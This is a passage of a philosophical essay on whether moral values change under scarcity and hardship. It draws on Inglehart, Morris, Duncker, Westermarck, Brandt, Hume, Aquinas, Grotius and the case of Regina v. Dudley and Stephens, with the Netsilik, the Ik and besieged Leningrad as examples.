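The rules of the Maasai, the Netsilik and the mothers of the Alto fit the particular hazards each group faced. Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, looked for a pattern across whole countries and proposed two hypotheses in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) and later work. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people give priority to whatever is in short supply, so insecure people care most about food, order and safety, while secure people care more about freedom, self-expression and having a say. According to the socialization hypothesis, people form their basic priorities while growing up and change them little afterwards. Together, these hypotheses predict that when a poor country grows rich, its values will take decades to change, mainly as people who grew up in safety replace those who did not.

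Inglehart tested this by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called those who picked the first two "materialists" and those who picked the last two "postmaterialists". In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 14 to 1 among people over 65, while postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists among those born after the Second World War. In surveys of the same generations up to 2006, people did not become markedly more materialist as they aged, which suggests that the gap was not just an effect of age.

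The early 1980s fit the theory less well. Unemployment rose across Western Europe, which should have made people feel less secure, yet the share of postmaterialists grew. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt offered an explanation in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies* (1991). Inflation was falling, so fewer people chose the goal of fighting rising prices. The list had no goal about jobs, so people worried about unemployment had to pick something else and could be counted as postmaterialists by default. Part of the apparent change in values was therefore a change in people's main economic problem, from inflation to unemployment. The large gap between generations is harder to explain this way, because old and young answered the same question in the same year.

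Inglehart's two hypotheses are meant to explain people's values, and they don't imply that people who grew up safe have better ones. The scarcity hypothesis doesn't require people to differ in what they ultimately care about, because someone who values both bread and free speech will put bread first when there is little of it. Only the socialization hypothesis implies a lasting difference between people. It predicts that a woman who was hungry as a girl will rank bread higher than her granddaughter who grew up well fed, even when both have plenty to eat. If that is right, the judge's condition e, in the notation used for the besieged family, would have to include the judge's childhood as well as current hunger.

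Infanticide at Pelly Bay ended too quickly to be a change of this kind. Twenty years after the mission opened, adults who had grown up when fathers could kill newborn girls were raising daughters. Either their options had changed but not their values, or conversion can change values faster than Inglehart's theory allows.

### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

Ian Morris, a British archaeologist and historian, offered a much broader explanation in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that a society's values depend mainly on how it gets energy, including food, fuel and the work of animals and machines. In his account, this limits how large the society can be and how it can organise its work. Societies whose values suit that organisation do better than their rivals, so those values spread over many generations, whether or not anyone understands why.

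Foragers live in small groups that move often and own little, so they have little use for chiefs or great wealth, and most forager societies disapprove of both. Farming supports far more people but needs heavy labour, protected property and someone to organise large works, so farmers came to accept kings, landlords and the rule of husbands over wives as right and natural. Morris recalls that as a student in Greece in the 1980s he met an old farmer riding home on a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Economies that run on coal and oil need educated, mobile workers and large markets, and people in them tend to reject political and sexual inequality, tolerate some inequality of wealth and strongly condemn violence.

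The evidence for this is a wide survey of anthropology and history, and the Netsilik fit its findings fairly well. Van den Steenhoven found that they had no chiefs and recognised no authority beyond the head of a family. They were also more tolerant of violence than most people today. He recorded eight killings between 1900 and 1940 that he classed as plain murder. The victims' relatives never took blood revenge, although some considered it. People gossiped, kept away from the killer or regretted the loss of a good hunter.

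The foragers of the Pacific coast of North America fit Morris's theory badly. They lived on salmon and other wild foods, but they had hereditary nobles, slaves and large differences in wealth. Morris can reply that the salmon runs were so rich that these people could settle in villages and store a surplus, as farmers do. That is reasonable, but it means the cause is storable wealth in one place rather than foraging or farming itself. A theory this broad also can't be tested the way a survey hypothesis can, because there are few independent cases and historians already know how each turned out.

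The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Morris in the same book. She distinguishes "positive" values, the ones people in a society actually hold, from "real moral values", the ones they ought to hold. Morris explains positive values. But people who hold a value don't regard it as a useful adaptation to their energy supply. The farmer on the donkey presumably thought that men really were entitled to ride. If he came to believe he held this view only because farming societies with obedient wives had outcompeted others, he would have some reason to doubt it. Korsgaard argues that a person deciding how to live can't simply look up which values the age requires, because valuing something includes thinking that it is worth valuing.

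Korsgaard also suggests that people may have some ability to recognise how they should treat one another, which social conditions distort. If so, farming would have made it easier for kings and husbands to spread an ideology that served them, and farmers' widespread belief in hierarchy would not be evidence that it was right for them. She and Morris could agree on the facts about ancient Egypt and still disagree about whether the peasants who revered Pharaoh were mistaken.

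Morris did not think they were. He argued that values exist only because people hold them, and that people always hold them in some particular society, so it makes little sense to judge farmers by a standard that belongs to no society. This goes beyond explaining farmers' values, since it implies that those values were as good for farmers as ours are for us. The evidence about energy doesn't support that conclusion by itself. Suppose a society needed slaves to survive against its neighbours. That would explain why its free citizens thought slavery acceptable, but a slave could accept the explanation and still ask why the society's survival should matter more than freedom.

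### Threat and the moral circle

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell set out a third theory in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). It concerns inclusiveness, meaning how many people (and perhaps animals) beyond family and group someone regards as having moral claims. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution gave people a flexible response to strangers, whereas some writers think it made human beings tribal and that this limits moral progress. Among our distant ancestors, strangers could bring disease, violence or competition for food, so hostility to them was useful when there were signs of such threats. Without those signs, people had more to gain from trade and cooperation. Water fleas have a comparable flexibility. The young of some species grow a protective spike or helmet only if the water carries the scent of predators.

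On this account, people can maintain a wide moral circle where disease is under control, food is secure and institutions keep the peace. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good. It developed mainly in the last three centuries, with the campaigns against slavery and for the rights of women, minorities and animals, and first in places that were becoming richer and safer. The circle can also shrink again when people see signs of threat. A false sign may have the same effect as a true one, which is why propagandists describe the people they want others to hate as vermin, parasites or carriers of disease.

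The studies of war and cooperation give this theory some support. In Barceló's reanalysis, violence made people more hostile to wartime enemies but not consistently to uninvolved outsiders, as we would expect if people respond to particular threats. However, Buchanan and Powell's historical evidence has the same weakness as Morris's. Wealth, education, printing and stable government all grew together, so it is difficult to show that safety caused the moral change.

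Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, during a long war with Napoleonic France and only a few years after fearing an invasion. The planters of the American South were among the richest people in the world, and they defended slavery more fiercely as they grew richer. Buchanan and Powell can explain the planters, because they think safety makes inclusiveness possible but doesn't guarantee it, and because planters lived in fear of revolt. Britain is harder for them to explain. They could say that the war gave Britons no reason to exclude enslaved Africans, since the threat came from the French. But if they can dismiss any threat as the wrong kind, their theory risks explaining every outcome. It would be more informative if it predicted which threats will make people exclude which outsiders.

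Buchanan and Powell, unlike Inglehart, claim that some values are better than others. They call the end of slavery progress for moral reasons, such as that the supposed differences between slaves and masters were false or irrelevant, and not because safe people oppose slavery. The biological part of their theory gives anyone who already wants an inclusive morality a reason to protect public health, food supplies and the rule of law, but it gives no reason to trust the judgement of safe people on every subject. People who have never been hungry may include many others in their moral circle and still not know what Arfeq should have done when he had two dogs, a wife and children to feed, and an old woman somewhere behind him on the ice.

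## When conduct changes, has the underlying value changed?

Samik explained why Arfeq left his mother-in-law out on the ice. He said that nobody wished old people harm, but that a man with two dogs and a family to feed could not do everything. Someone who heard only what Arfeq did would probably conclude that the Netsilik cared less about old people than we do. But if Samik was right, the Netsilik and a shocked visitor might value the same things and differ only about what Arfeq was able to do. In 1939 the German psychologist Karl Duncker developed this kind of reasoning into a general argument against ethical relativism, which he understood as the claim that nothing in people's moral psychology is the same everywhere.

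### One act, several meanings

Duncker accepted that societies judge the same practices differently, but he argued that two groups differ in their basic valuations only if they judge the same thing and reach opposite verdicts (Ragsdale 2003, *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*). In his view, people judge an act's situational meaning, which is what the act amounts to for those who do it, given their beliefs and options. They don't judge the bare outward act, such as handing over coins or walking away from a tent. So before we attribute a disagreement to values, we have to find out whether the act meant the same to both groups. Duncker thought relativists had failed to do this. He proposed that an act with the same meaning gets the same valuation everywhere, so where verdicts differ, meanings must differ too.

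His example was lending at interest, which was a sin in biblical times and is now routine. Duncker argued that people in those days usually borrowed because they were in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting a neighbour's misery. In a capitalist economy people borrow to invest in something profitable, and it seems fair to give the lender a share. On this account, we and the ancient Israelites would have different basic valuations only if we approved of squeezing a starving neighbour, or if they would have condemned sharing the profits of a business. (Medieval church lawyers are a difficulty for Duncker, since they condemned interest even on loans to prosperous merchants.)

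Solomon Asch, an American psychologist, took the argument further in *Social Psychology* (1952). He pointed out that absolutists and relativists both treat an act such as leaving a parent behind as having a fixed meaning. An absolutist thinks the act is wrong whatever the circumstances, while a relativist finds a society that permits it and concludes that the same act is wrong in one society and right in another. Asch thought that an act gets its meaning from its surroundings, much as a grey square looks lighter on black paper than on white, and he called this "relational determination". If he was right, moral judgements can vary with circumstances while the principles behind them stay the same.

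Ragsdale looked for this pattern in a survey that asks people to rank words such as "equality" by importance. When he asked people what the words meant to them, those who ranked equality high described something very different from those who ranked it low. That fits Duncker's hypothesis, but people may also describe equality as dull uniformity because they already dislike it.

The American philosopher James Rachels gave the argument its textbook form in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), using the Arctic cases. He argued that Inuit parents who killed newborn girls cared about their children as much as other parents do. Food was scarce, and a mother nursed each child for years and could carry only one when the camp moved. Families needed boys because so many hunters died young. Parents killed a baby as a last resort, so that the family could live. Rachels also argued that all societies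 must share some values, such as care for the young, because a society without them would die out.

Some of the Netsilik evidence fits this badly. If van den Steenhoven is right, Ogpingalik spared his tenth daughter because he was in a good mood, which makes it less likely that killing the first nine was a last resort. A society can also survive while caring much more about its sons than its daughters, so the need to survive guarantees less agreement than Rachels suggested. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) cautions that anyone who says two groups are applying one shared value to different circumstances has to show that this is the best explanation of their disagreement. People who say this often show only that it is a possible explanation.

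### Disagreements that survive agreement on the facts

The Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck had granted much of Duncker's case seven years earlier, in *Ethical Relativity* (1932). He attributed the killing of old people among nomadic hunters, and most infanticide, to hardship. He thought people practised human sacrifice because they feared that an angry god was about to destroy them and offered it one life to save the rest. He called this a method of life insurance, absurd but no crueller than sending soldiers to die for their country. He thought such disagreements were compatible with moral judgements being objectively true.

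But Westermarck thought other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same beliefs. People differ about what they owe to outsiders and to animals, and about how far they must put other people's interests before their own. He traced these differences to emotion. Two people can understand a danger equally well, yet one may be brave and the other afraid, and people who see the same suffering can feel very different amounts of pity. If he was right, two neighbours in a famine could agree on how much bread there is and who will die without it, and still disagree about how much the owner must give away.

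Westermarck once put the problem to the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who replied that people would agree if their moral consciousness were "sufficiently developed". Westermarck objected that in practice "sufficiently developed" could only mean agreeing with the speaker.

In the Gifford Lectures' *Moral Rules*, the philosopher Alexander Macbeath describes an island where attitudes to outsiders seem to support Westermarck. When the anthropologist Ian Hogbin went to Wogeo, off the coast of New Guinea, in 1934, about 900 people lived there in five districts. They shared customs, and nearly all the adults knew one another. They strongly condemned theft and adultery within a clan or village, minded them less between villages in the same district, and saw nothing wrong in them when the victim came from another district. A man would boast about sleeping with the wife of someone from across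 the island, but if the husband came from his own district, he felt ashamed in the husband's presence, even when he knew the husband suspected nothing. Ignorance can't explain the difference, nor can a belief that people in the other districts were less than human, because the islanders plainly recognised one another as human beings.

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, looked for a disagreement that different beliefs could not explain. He studied the Hopi of the American Southwest at first hand, because ordinary ethnographies rarely recorded enough about people's beliefs to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* reports that Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. "Sometimes they get tired and die," one informant told Brandt. "Nobody objects to this." Brandt tried to trace this attitude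 to some belief that white Americans did not share, but his informants believed neither that birds feel no pain nor that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954) he concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude.

Westermarck's history of cruelty to animals in Britain suggests a gap in Brandt's case. Crowds there enjoyed bull-baiting into the nineteenth century, and as late as 1824 Robert Peel argued in Parliament against banning it. People already knew that bulls feel pain. Westermarck thought attitudes changed partly because sympathy grew and partly because people began to picture the animals' suffering more vividly. The Hopi may likewise have known that the birds suffered without giving it much thought. If so, they shared Brandt's beliefs but were less aware of the suffering, and we can't be sure they would still have disagreed with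 him if they had been as aware of it as he was.

### Can anyone show that a disagreement is basic?

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks that no study like Brandt's can succeed. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she used Duncker's idea of situational meaning to argue that every practice and remark has a meaning peculiar to its culture, so an outsider can never be certain that two cultures that seem to disagree are talking about the same thing. Brandt found a basic disagreement about cruelty to birds only if the game with the string meant the same thing to the Hopi as it did to him, and she sees no way to establish that.

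John Doris and Alexandra Plakias defended the search for such disagreements in a 2008 paper, and the encyclopedia article on moral psychology, which Doris co-wrote, gives the same reply. Careful observation and interviews can tell us a good deal about what a practice means to people. If Moody-Adams's argument worked, it would also leave Duncker's own hypothesis without support, because someone who says that the Hopi and white Americans share a valuation needs to know what the game means to the Hopi. Zinken and Costall (2019), in *Diversity and Invariance in Human Social Action*, draw on Duncker to argue that close attention to what people do in a situation helps to reveal the constant features that make local differences intelligible.

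Doris and Plakias use the term "defusing explanations" for attempts to trace moral disagreement to ignorance, bias or irrationality. They think that none of these explains some disagreements, and their main example is a code of honor that began with a kind of insecurity. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that herders who cannot rely on the law to protect their animals need a reputation for answering any insult with force. Herders from remote parts of Britain brought this code to the American South. Herding has almost disappeared there and people can now call the police, but white southerners are still more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" after various affronts.

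Nisbett and Cohen also sent job applications to hundreds of employers around the country in the name of a 27-year-old man from Michigan. In some letters he admitted killing a man in a fight, after the man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In others he admitted stealing cars when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from the South were significantly more sympathetic to the killer, while the car thief got the same response from both regions. Doris and his co-authors find it hard to think of any fact about the fight on which southern and northern employers would have disagreed.

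Duncker could have suggested that southerners approve of self-protection, as northerners do, and disagree only about when a man needs it. In an honour culture an insult implies that the target is weak enough to bully, so a man who lets it pass may invite worse treatment. The letters make this explanation less likely, because all the employers read the same story about a man from Michigan, whose safety didn't depend on the customs of their own towns. They may still have imagined the scene differently. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object instead that northerners also excuse such violence to some extent, so the study shows a difference in how strongly people disapprove rather than a real moral disagreement. They prefer a study of Maya people in the Mexican state of Chiapas. Rural Maya judged that causing a harm was no worse than letting the same harm happen, whereas Maya in a nearby town thought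 it considerably worse. People who disagree about that could also disagree about whether refusing bread to a starving man is as bad as taking it from him.

### What would count against Duncker

If we may always suppose a difference in meaning when verdicts differ, no observation could count against Duncker's hypothesis, and it would not tell us whether the Netsilik or the starving people of Leningrad kept their values. His defenders can explain every case so far in this way, and each explanation may be true. They can say that the medieval lawyers who condemned commercial interest must have thought that money was barren, that adultery on Wogeo meant betraying a companion when the husband lived nearby but not when he lived across the island, and that the Hopi children's game must have had some meaning that Brandt missed.

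Part of the problem is the word "meaning". Duncker wrote that interest no longer means exploitation, but to call something exploitation is already to condemn it. If the meaning of an act includes a verdict on it, acts with the same meaning will get the same verdict by definition. To make the hypothesis testable, we have to describe meanings in terms both sides could accept, for example by stating who borrowed, what they needed the money for and what would have happened without it.

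With that restriction, some findings would count against Duncker. Suppose that before two groups judge an act, a researcher asks them to describe it, including who gets hurt, how much, what else the agent could have done and what will follow. If the groups describe the act the same way but judge it differently, the hypothesis fails for that act. It also fails if people accept that they were wrong about one of these facts but keep the verdict that was supposed to depend on it. A defender may still propose another difference in meaning, but should specify it and find evidence for it apart from the disagreement itself. Brandt came close to such a test with the Hopi, and the result went against Duncker on the beliefs he checked.

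The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to presume some agreement all the same. If we thought that a foreign people had dozens of false beliefs about trees, we should suspect that we had mistranslated their word for "tree". Davidson believed that the same holds for moral words, so people can disagree about right and wrong only against a background of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on relativism notes that critics think moral words may be more like "amusing", and we don't suspect a mistranslation when foreigners laugh at different jokes. Even if Davidson was right, people who agree about much of morality can still really disagree about birds, or about who should eat last.

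Hardship adds a complication that Duncker's examples lack. A hungry man may come to see his neighbour as already dying, and so think bread would be wasted on him. His description of the situation has changed, as Duncker would expect. But he may have adopted the new description because he wanted the bread. In that case, what he cares about has changed what withholding bread means to him, and we can't use the new meaning to show that his values stayed the same.

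### Four tests

When a norm changes under hardship, we can often compare the same community before, during and after, which nobody can do with ancient Israelites and modern bankers. Four questions help to distinguish people who kept a value but could not act on it from people who lost it:

1. Do they go back to the old conduct when conditions ease?
2. Do they feel guilt or regret about what they did?
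3. Do they still help others when helping costs them little?
4. Do they defend the new conduct as right, or only plead that they had no choice?

If people return to their old conduct, that is good evidence that circumstances caused the change, though they may also start sharing again merely because it has become useful. A failure to return is harder to interpret. Neighbours may each be waiting for the others to begin, as in the besieged apartment house. A practice can also continue after its original cause has gone because it has acquired a new purpose. Westermarck noted that some peoples went on killing the old after they had become prosperous, partly from habit and partly to spare them a lingering death. As in Duncker's example, the outward act stayed the same while its meaning changed, but here people went on approving of it.

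Guilt shows which rules people still accept. The men of Wogeo felt ashamed only before husbands from their own district, so their shame marked where the rule against adultery stopped. Regret without guilt is weaker evidence of which rules people accept. A mother may grieve all her life for a child she could not feed and not think she did anything wrong. Her grief shows that she loved the child, but it doesn't show what she thought she owed the child. People who feel nothing may still accept a rule and be too exhausted to feel guilty about breaking it.

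While the hardship lasts, the most useful of the four signs is whether people still give help that is easy for them, because a lack of means can't explain their failure to give it. Fetching a neighbour's water takes a healthy man five minutes but may be more than a starving man can manage, so a warning or a gentle word is a fairer test. People who still offer these care to some degree, though they may care less than they used to.

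People's defences of their own conduct are most informative when we look at which cases they cover. Someone who says that a family may refuse to share its bread in a siege could be applying the values they always had to a new situation. If they now think that a family with a full larder may also refuse, Duncker's explanation no longer works, because that family isn't facing the emergency that was supposed to change what refusing means.

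The southern code of honour is hard to explain by circumstances alone. It outlasted the herds and the lawlessness that made it useful, people in surveys defend it as right, and employers showed sympathy for a man whose fight had nothing to do with them. This evidence doesn't address guilt, but it suggests that many southerners have come to value for its own sake a rule that began as protection.

### The Ik and Leningrad

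The Ik pass the test of reversion. They seemed a different people to Heine in 1983, and Townsend saw households sharing every day from 2016. But most of the adults Townsend tested had not yet been born in 1966, so the evidence is about the community and doesn't show that any particular person who had snatched food from a relative went back to sharing it.

Turnbull's report that people mended their roofs at night is the closest we have to evidence of guilt, but they could have done this to avoid a debt without feeling bad about it. We also lack a reliable record of how starving Ik justified their conduct. Charles Oodong, a young Ik leader, wants to correct Turnbull's portrait of his people. This shows that he thinks such selfishness is shameful now, when he has enough to eat.

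In Turnbull's account, the Ik behaved worst when helping would have taken little. He wrote that mothers put their babies down carelessly, although doing it gently would have taken no more food. If that was common, scarcity alone can't explain it, and either numbness or a real loss of care must have played a part. This would be the strongest evidence that the Ik's values did not survive, but we have little reason to trust it, because Heine found Turnbull's work full of errors.

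There is some evidence from Leningrad on all four questions. The guilt that many families felt once they had food again is better evidence than the recovery of the Ik, because it concerns the same people during and after the famine. We know less about whether these families became as generous to strangers as they were before the war. Dima's lies about the millet suggest that some people felt guilty even during the famine.

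The contempt for "dystrophics" looks like a failure to give even the easiest help. Apathy doesn't explain it well, because hatred takes some energy. Fear of theft could explain part of it, but to judge how much, we would need to know how the same people treated a starving person who posed no threat, such as a child too weak to stand.

Leningraders who defended what they had done mostly appealed to the emergency. They argued that food was wasted on someone who was about to die, which does not justify taking bread from the healthy. They also still condemned people who stole from children. This suggests that most of those who left a record kept their old values, however badly they behaved. But the record is biased towards that conclusion, because guilt gives people a reason to write, and people who permanently stopped caring that winter lacked that reason.

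## Does an emergency suspend a duty, or only excuse breaking it?

Leningraders who cited the emergency to defend what they had done could have meant that the act was not wrong in those circumstances, which is a justification, or that it was wrong but they were not fully to blame, which is an excuse. Suppose the father in the besieged apartment house takes a loaf from a neighbour's flat in the third month of the siege. If hunger justifies this, a passer-by may help him carry the bread, and the father has nothing to be ashamed of. If hunger only excuses it, the passer-by should try to stop him, though nobody should be hard on him afterwards. Dima, who ate his daughter's millet and said he couldn't help himself, was offering an excuse.

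A more radical possibility is that in bad enough conditions the rule against taking other people's bread no longer applies, so the father has nothing to justify or excuse.

### Hume's starving city

In *Of Justice*, section three of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that justice owes its existence and all its merit to its usefulness. By justice he mainly meant the rules about property and promises. He tested the claim by imagining changes in people's circumstances and asking whether they would still have any use for such rules.

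If there were more of everything than anyone could want, nobody would bother to call anything "mine", since anyone who lost a thing could easily replace it. Hume pointed out that we already treat air this way, and that a dry country with plenty of land may treat water as property but not land. People would also have no use for property if they all cared about others as much as about themselves, as some married couples do. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are limited, but work can increase them. People favour themselves and their friends, but they can learn the advantages of fair dealing. Rules of property bind us because they are useful in these conditions.

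Hume then supposed a society so short of necessities that no amount of thrift or work could keep most of its members from dying. He argued that the strict rules of justice lapse there, because justice is useful for keeping people happy and secure by preserving order, and people about to perish have nothing worse to fear from disorder. He thought it no crime for survivors of a shipwreck to seize whatever would keep them alive, no matter who owned it. He also didn't expect people starving in a besieged city to die out of respect for rules that made sense in other situations.

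Hume wrote that people in such an emergency may save themselves by any means "which prudence can dictate, or humanity permit", so ordinary compassion still limits what they may do after the rules of property have lapsed. He also noted that in less urgent cases the authorities open granaries without the owners' consent. He asked whether people with no government would do wrong if they divided the bread equally in a famine, even by force, and clearly expected the answer to be no. Equal division is itself a rule about who should get what, so people who enforced it would still be acting on an idea of fairness after abandoning the old rule of ownership.

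John Rawls made Hume's argument part of modern political theory. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) uses the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions in which cooperation is both possible and necessary. People must have different aims, make conflicting claims, and be close enough in power that no one can dominate the rest. Scarcity must be moderate, so that people need to cooperate but their joint efforts are not bound to fail. Outside these circumstances, Rawls says, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there is no occasion for physical courage where nothing threatens life or limb.

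The comparison with courage suits abundance better than famine. People who have plenty have no conflicting claims to settle, but starving people have more than ever. They may be unable to agree on a division or enforce it, and even a fair one may not save them. *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* (Estlund, 2016) distinguishes the conditions in which people need rules of justice, those in which such rules emerge, and those in which the standard of justice applies. The paper is about societies much better than ours, but the distinction is useful here too. If a law that made people drive on the left expired, the left could remain the correct side for some time. Similarly, theft may still be unjust in a city that has stopped punishing thieves, although Estlund thinks a standard probably lapses if nothing upholds it for long enough.

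Hume's own test of usefulness also gives a different result from the one he expected. Even in the siege of Leningrad, most civilians survived, many of them because of the ration. A rule against stealing ration cards was therefore more useful during the siege than most property rules are in peacetime. By Hume's reasoning, it should have bound people more strictly, and Leningraders themselves thought it did.

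### Killing, care and the powerless

Hume's argument is mainly about property. It doesn't release parents from feeding their children, because that duty doesn't depend on a useful convention about ownership. Hume also extended the argument to violence. He wrote that war suspends justice between the two sides and replaces it with the laws of war, and that a nation whose enemies ignore those laws must ignore them too. Similarly, he wrote that a good man who falls among ruffians may seize any sword he can find and look after only himself. In both cases, the argument permits harm to people who pose a threat. It doesn't show that a starving man may kill a harmless neighbour, and compassion would forbid it.

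But compassion may not protect the neighbour for long. If justice lapses in a famine, the weak have to rely on other people's compassion, which starvation seemed to dull in many Leningraders.

Another passage in the same work makes this worse. Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. He believed animals are in this position. He added that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were in it too, and that Europeans had thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. His wording suggests he thought this was a mistake, but by his argument, Europeans would have owed the Indians only gentle treatment if they really had been that weak.

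Starvation can put people in these creatures' position. By January a bedridden Leningrader could neither resist a thief nor take revenge on one. If justice requires rough equality of power, starvation deprives her of its protection when she most needs it. Hume could reply that he was describing a permanently weaker species, whereas she may recover her strength and belongs to a society that needs general rules. *The Circumstances of Justice* (Hope 2010) defends him against the related charge, made by Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, that his account reduces justice to mutual advantage. If Hope is right, the Leningrader doesn't lose her claim to justice merely because she has nothing to offer in return. But Hume's stated reason for excluding the creatures was that nobody suffers any inconvenience from oppressing them, and in January that was also true of her.

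### The right of necessity

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that a starving man could take bread without breaking any rule. In *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argued that material things exist to meet human needs and that human laws dividing them into private property cannot cancel this purpose. The rich therefore owe the poor whatever they have beyond their own needs. Normally each owner decides whom to help, since nobody can help everyone. But someone whose need is obvious and urgent, and who has no other remedy, may take what is necessary, openly or in secret. Aquinas said this is not theft, properly speaking, because the need makes the thing the taker's own. An old church ruling had set three weeks' penance for people who stole out of hunger, but he replied that it applied only when the need was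 not urgent.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reached a similar view in *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of *The Law of War and Peace* (1625). He held that people originally used the earth in common and later agreed to divide it. He thought they would have wanted to depart from natural fairness as little as possible, so they would have said, if asked, that their agreement made an exception for starvation. He gave this as the reason everyone on a ship must share their private provisions when food runs short on a voyage.

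Grotius set three limits on taking another person's property out of need. The needy person must first try everything else, such as appealing to a magistrate or begging the owner. Grotius cited Plato's rule that you may draw from a neighbour's well only after digging for water on your own land. Nobody may take from an owner who is in equal need, and whoever takes property must return it or pay for it when they can. *Grotius Property Right and Necessity Right* describes pressing necessity as cancelling all private rights, which would bring Grotius close to Hume. His limits fit better with an exception to property rights, since an owner whose rights had been cancelled would have no better claim than the taker and no right to repayment.

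Bierson and Sigourney (2023), in *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas*, support the right of necessity with invented cases. In one, your child is dying and Grushenka has the only dose of the cure, which she keeps on a shelf because she likes looking at it. They assume readers will agree that you may take it. In another, your neighbour Nikolay has the only dose and needs it for his own dying child, so you may not take it. If the dose were yours, though, you may give it to your child and let his die.

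Suppose instead that you own the medicine, but your child can take it only with an antihistamine that Grushenka has and doesn't need. Taking the antihistamine seems permissible, even though you again take someone's property and Nikolay's child again dies. This counts against the explanation that taking Nikolay's medicine is wrong because the theft and his child's death together outweigh your reason to save your own child. Bierson and Sigourney conclude that your need limits what Grushenka owns but not what Nikolay owns, because he needs the medicine too.

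They use this result against Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a man who can't get food any other way in a great famine, and takes it by force or stealth, is "totally Excused". On their reading, Hobbes thought that extreme need dissolves justice altogether, which would allow the starving to rob each other as well as the rich. The same objection applies to Hume, who thought everyone in the besieged city could provide for themselves.

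In a siege, then, the right of necessity permits much less than Hume did. Almost everyone needs the little they have, so a hungry person may take food only from the few with plenty, such as officials with private supplies. But it is hard to say who has plenty. A woman who has saved three days' bread doesn't need all of it today, and it may keep her alive next week. Bierson and Sigourney admit that they leave "need" undefined and that its vagueness makes them uneasy.

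### Four men in a boat

In 1884 an English court had to decide whether necessity could justify killing. The facts come from the jury's findings, which the Lord Chief Justice read out (Coleridge, in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*). On 5 July a storm left Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man called Brooks and a boy of 17, Richard Parker, in an open boat 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. They had two tins of turnips, and on the fourth day they caught a small turtle. By the twentieth day they had eaten nothing for eight days. Dudley had proposed drawing lots to decide who should die, but Brooks refused, and nobody asked Parker. With Stephens's agreement, Dudley then killed Parker, who was lying helpless in the bottom of the boat. All three men fed on the body until a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker and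 that he would probably have died before them, but also that there was no more need to kill him than any of the others.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Coleridge gave the court's unanimous judgment that this was murder. He cited the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who held that a man ought to die himself rather than kill an innocent person, and that in England even stealing food from hunger was a crime. Francis Bacon had held that a man was justified in pushing another off a floating plank to save his own life, but Coleridge declined to follow him. Coleridge said that self-preservation is generally a duty, but that a captain may have a duty to die for his crew. He also asked who was to judge when killing was necessary, and how anyone could compare the value of lives. The person deciding would be the one who stood to gain, and in this boat the men had chosen to kill the youngest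 and weakest. His colleague Grove added that if the men had been justified and no ship had come, two of the survivors could justifiably have killed the third, and then the stronger could have killed the weaker, so that three people might die to give the fourth a chance.

Coleridge's question about who should judge applies to theft as well as killing, and to anyone who judges while starving. *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Severe Scarcity Condition*, which uses Hume's theory as a test case, argues that shortages also make it harder for people to tell what is morally relevant. The Leningraders who decided that bread was wasted on a dying relative are an example. This is a good reason not to let people rule on their own emergencies, but it doesn't rule out that an emergency could justify the act, since people with a stake in the judgment are sometimes right.

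The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted this to six months in prison. Coleridge had refused to treat temptation even as an excuse, although he conceded that "we are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves" and left mercy to the Crown. German law recognises the kind of excuse he rejected. Someone who breaks the law to save their own life, or that of a relative, from an immediate danger they can't otherwise avoid may have acted unlawfully but without guilt. The practical results can be similar, but the English approach keeps the rule strict and makes leniency a favour, whereas German law excuses people because it would be unfair to blame them for not being heroic.

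### Rules about who will live

If the men had drawn lots, Coleridge's objection that the killers judged their own case would have been weaker, because chance would have chosen the victim. Killing Parker would still have been hard to defend if he had not agreed to the lottery. But the possibility of a fair procedure raises the question of whether justice really is useless to people who can't all survive.

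Hubin (1989), in *Scarcity and the Demands of Justice*, proposes that when there isn't enough to give everyone an acceptable minimum, society should arrange its inequalities so that as few people as possible fall below it. Suppose the 20 people on the besieged staircase each need 250 grams of bread a day to survive and have 4 kilograms between them. Hume's equal division would give each of them 200 grams, and all 20 would slowly starve. Hubin's principle would give 16 people enough and leave four with nothing. It doesn't determine which four, so the neighbours would need another rule to decide.

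In *Ethics for a Broken World* (2011), the philosopher Tim Mulgan imagines a society that has such a rule. The book takes the form of lectures given in a future where a damaged climate has left too little for everyone to live. The lecturer teaches the philosophy of our own "affluent" age as history, and Rawls's assumption that a society can meet everyone's basic needs no longer holds. People in this society hold "survival lotteries", procedures that decide who lives and who dies, and they still argue about what makes one fair.

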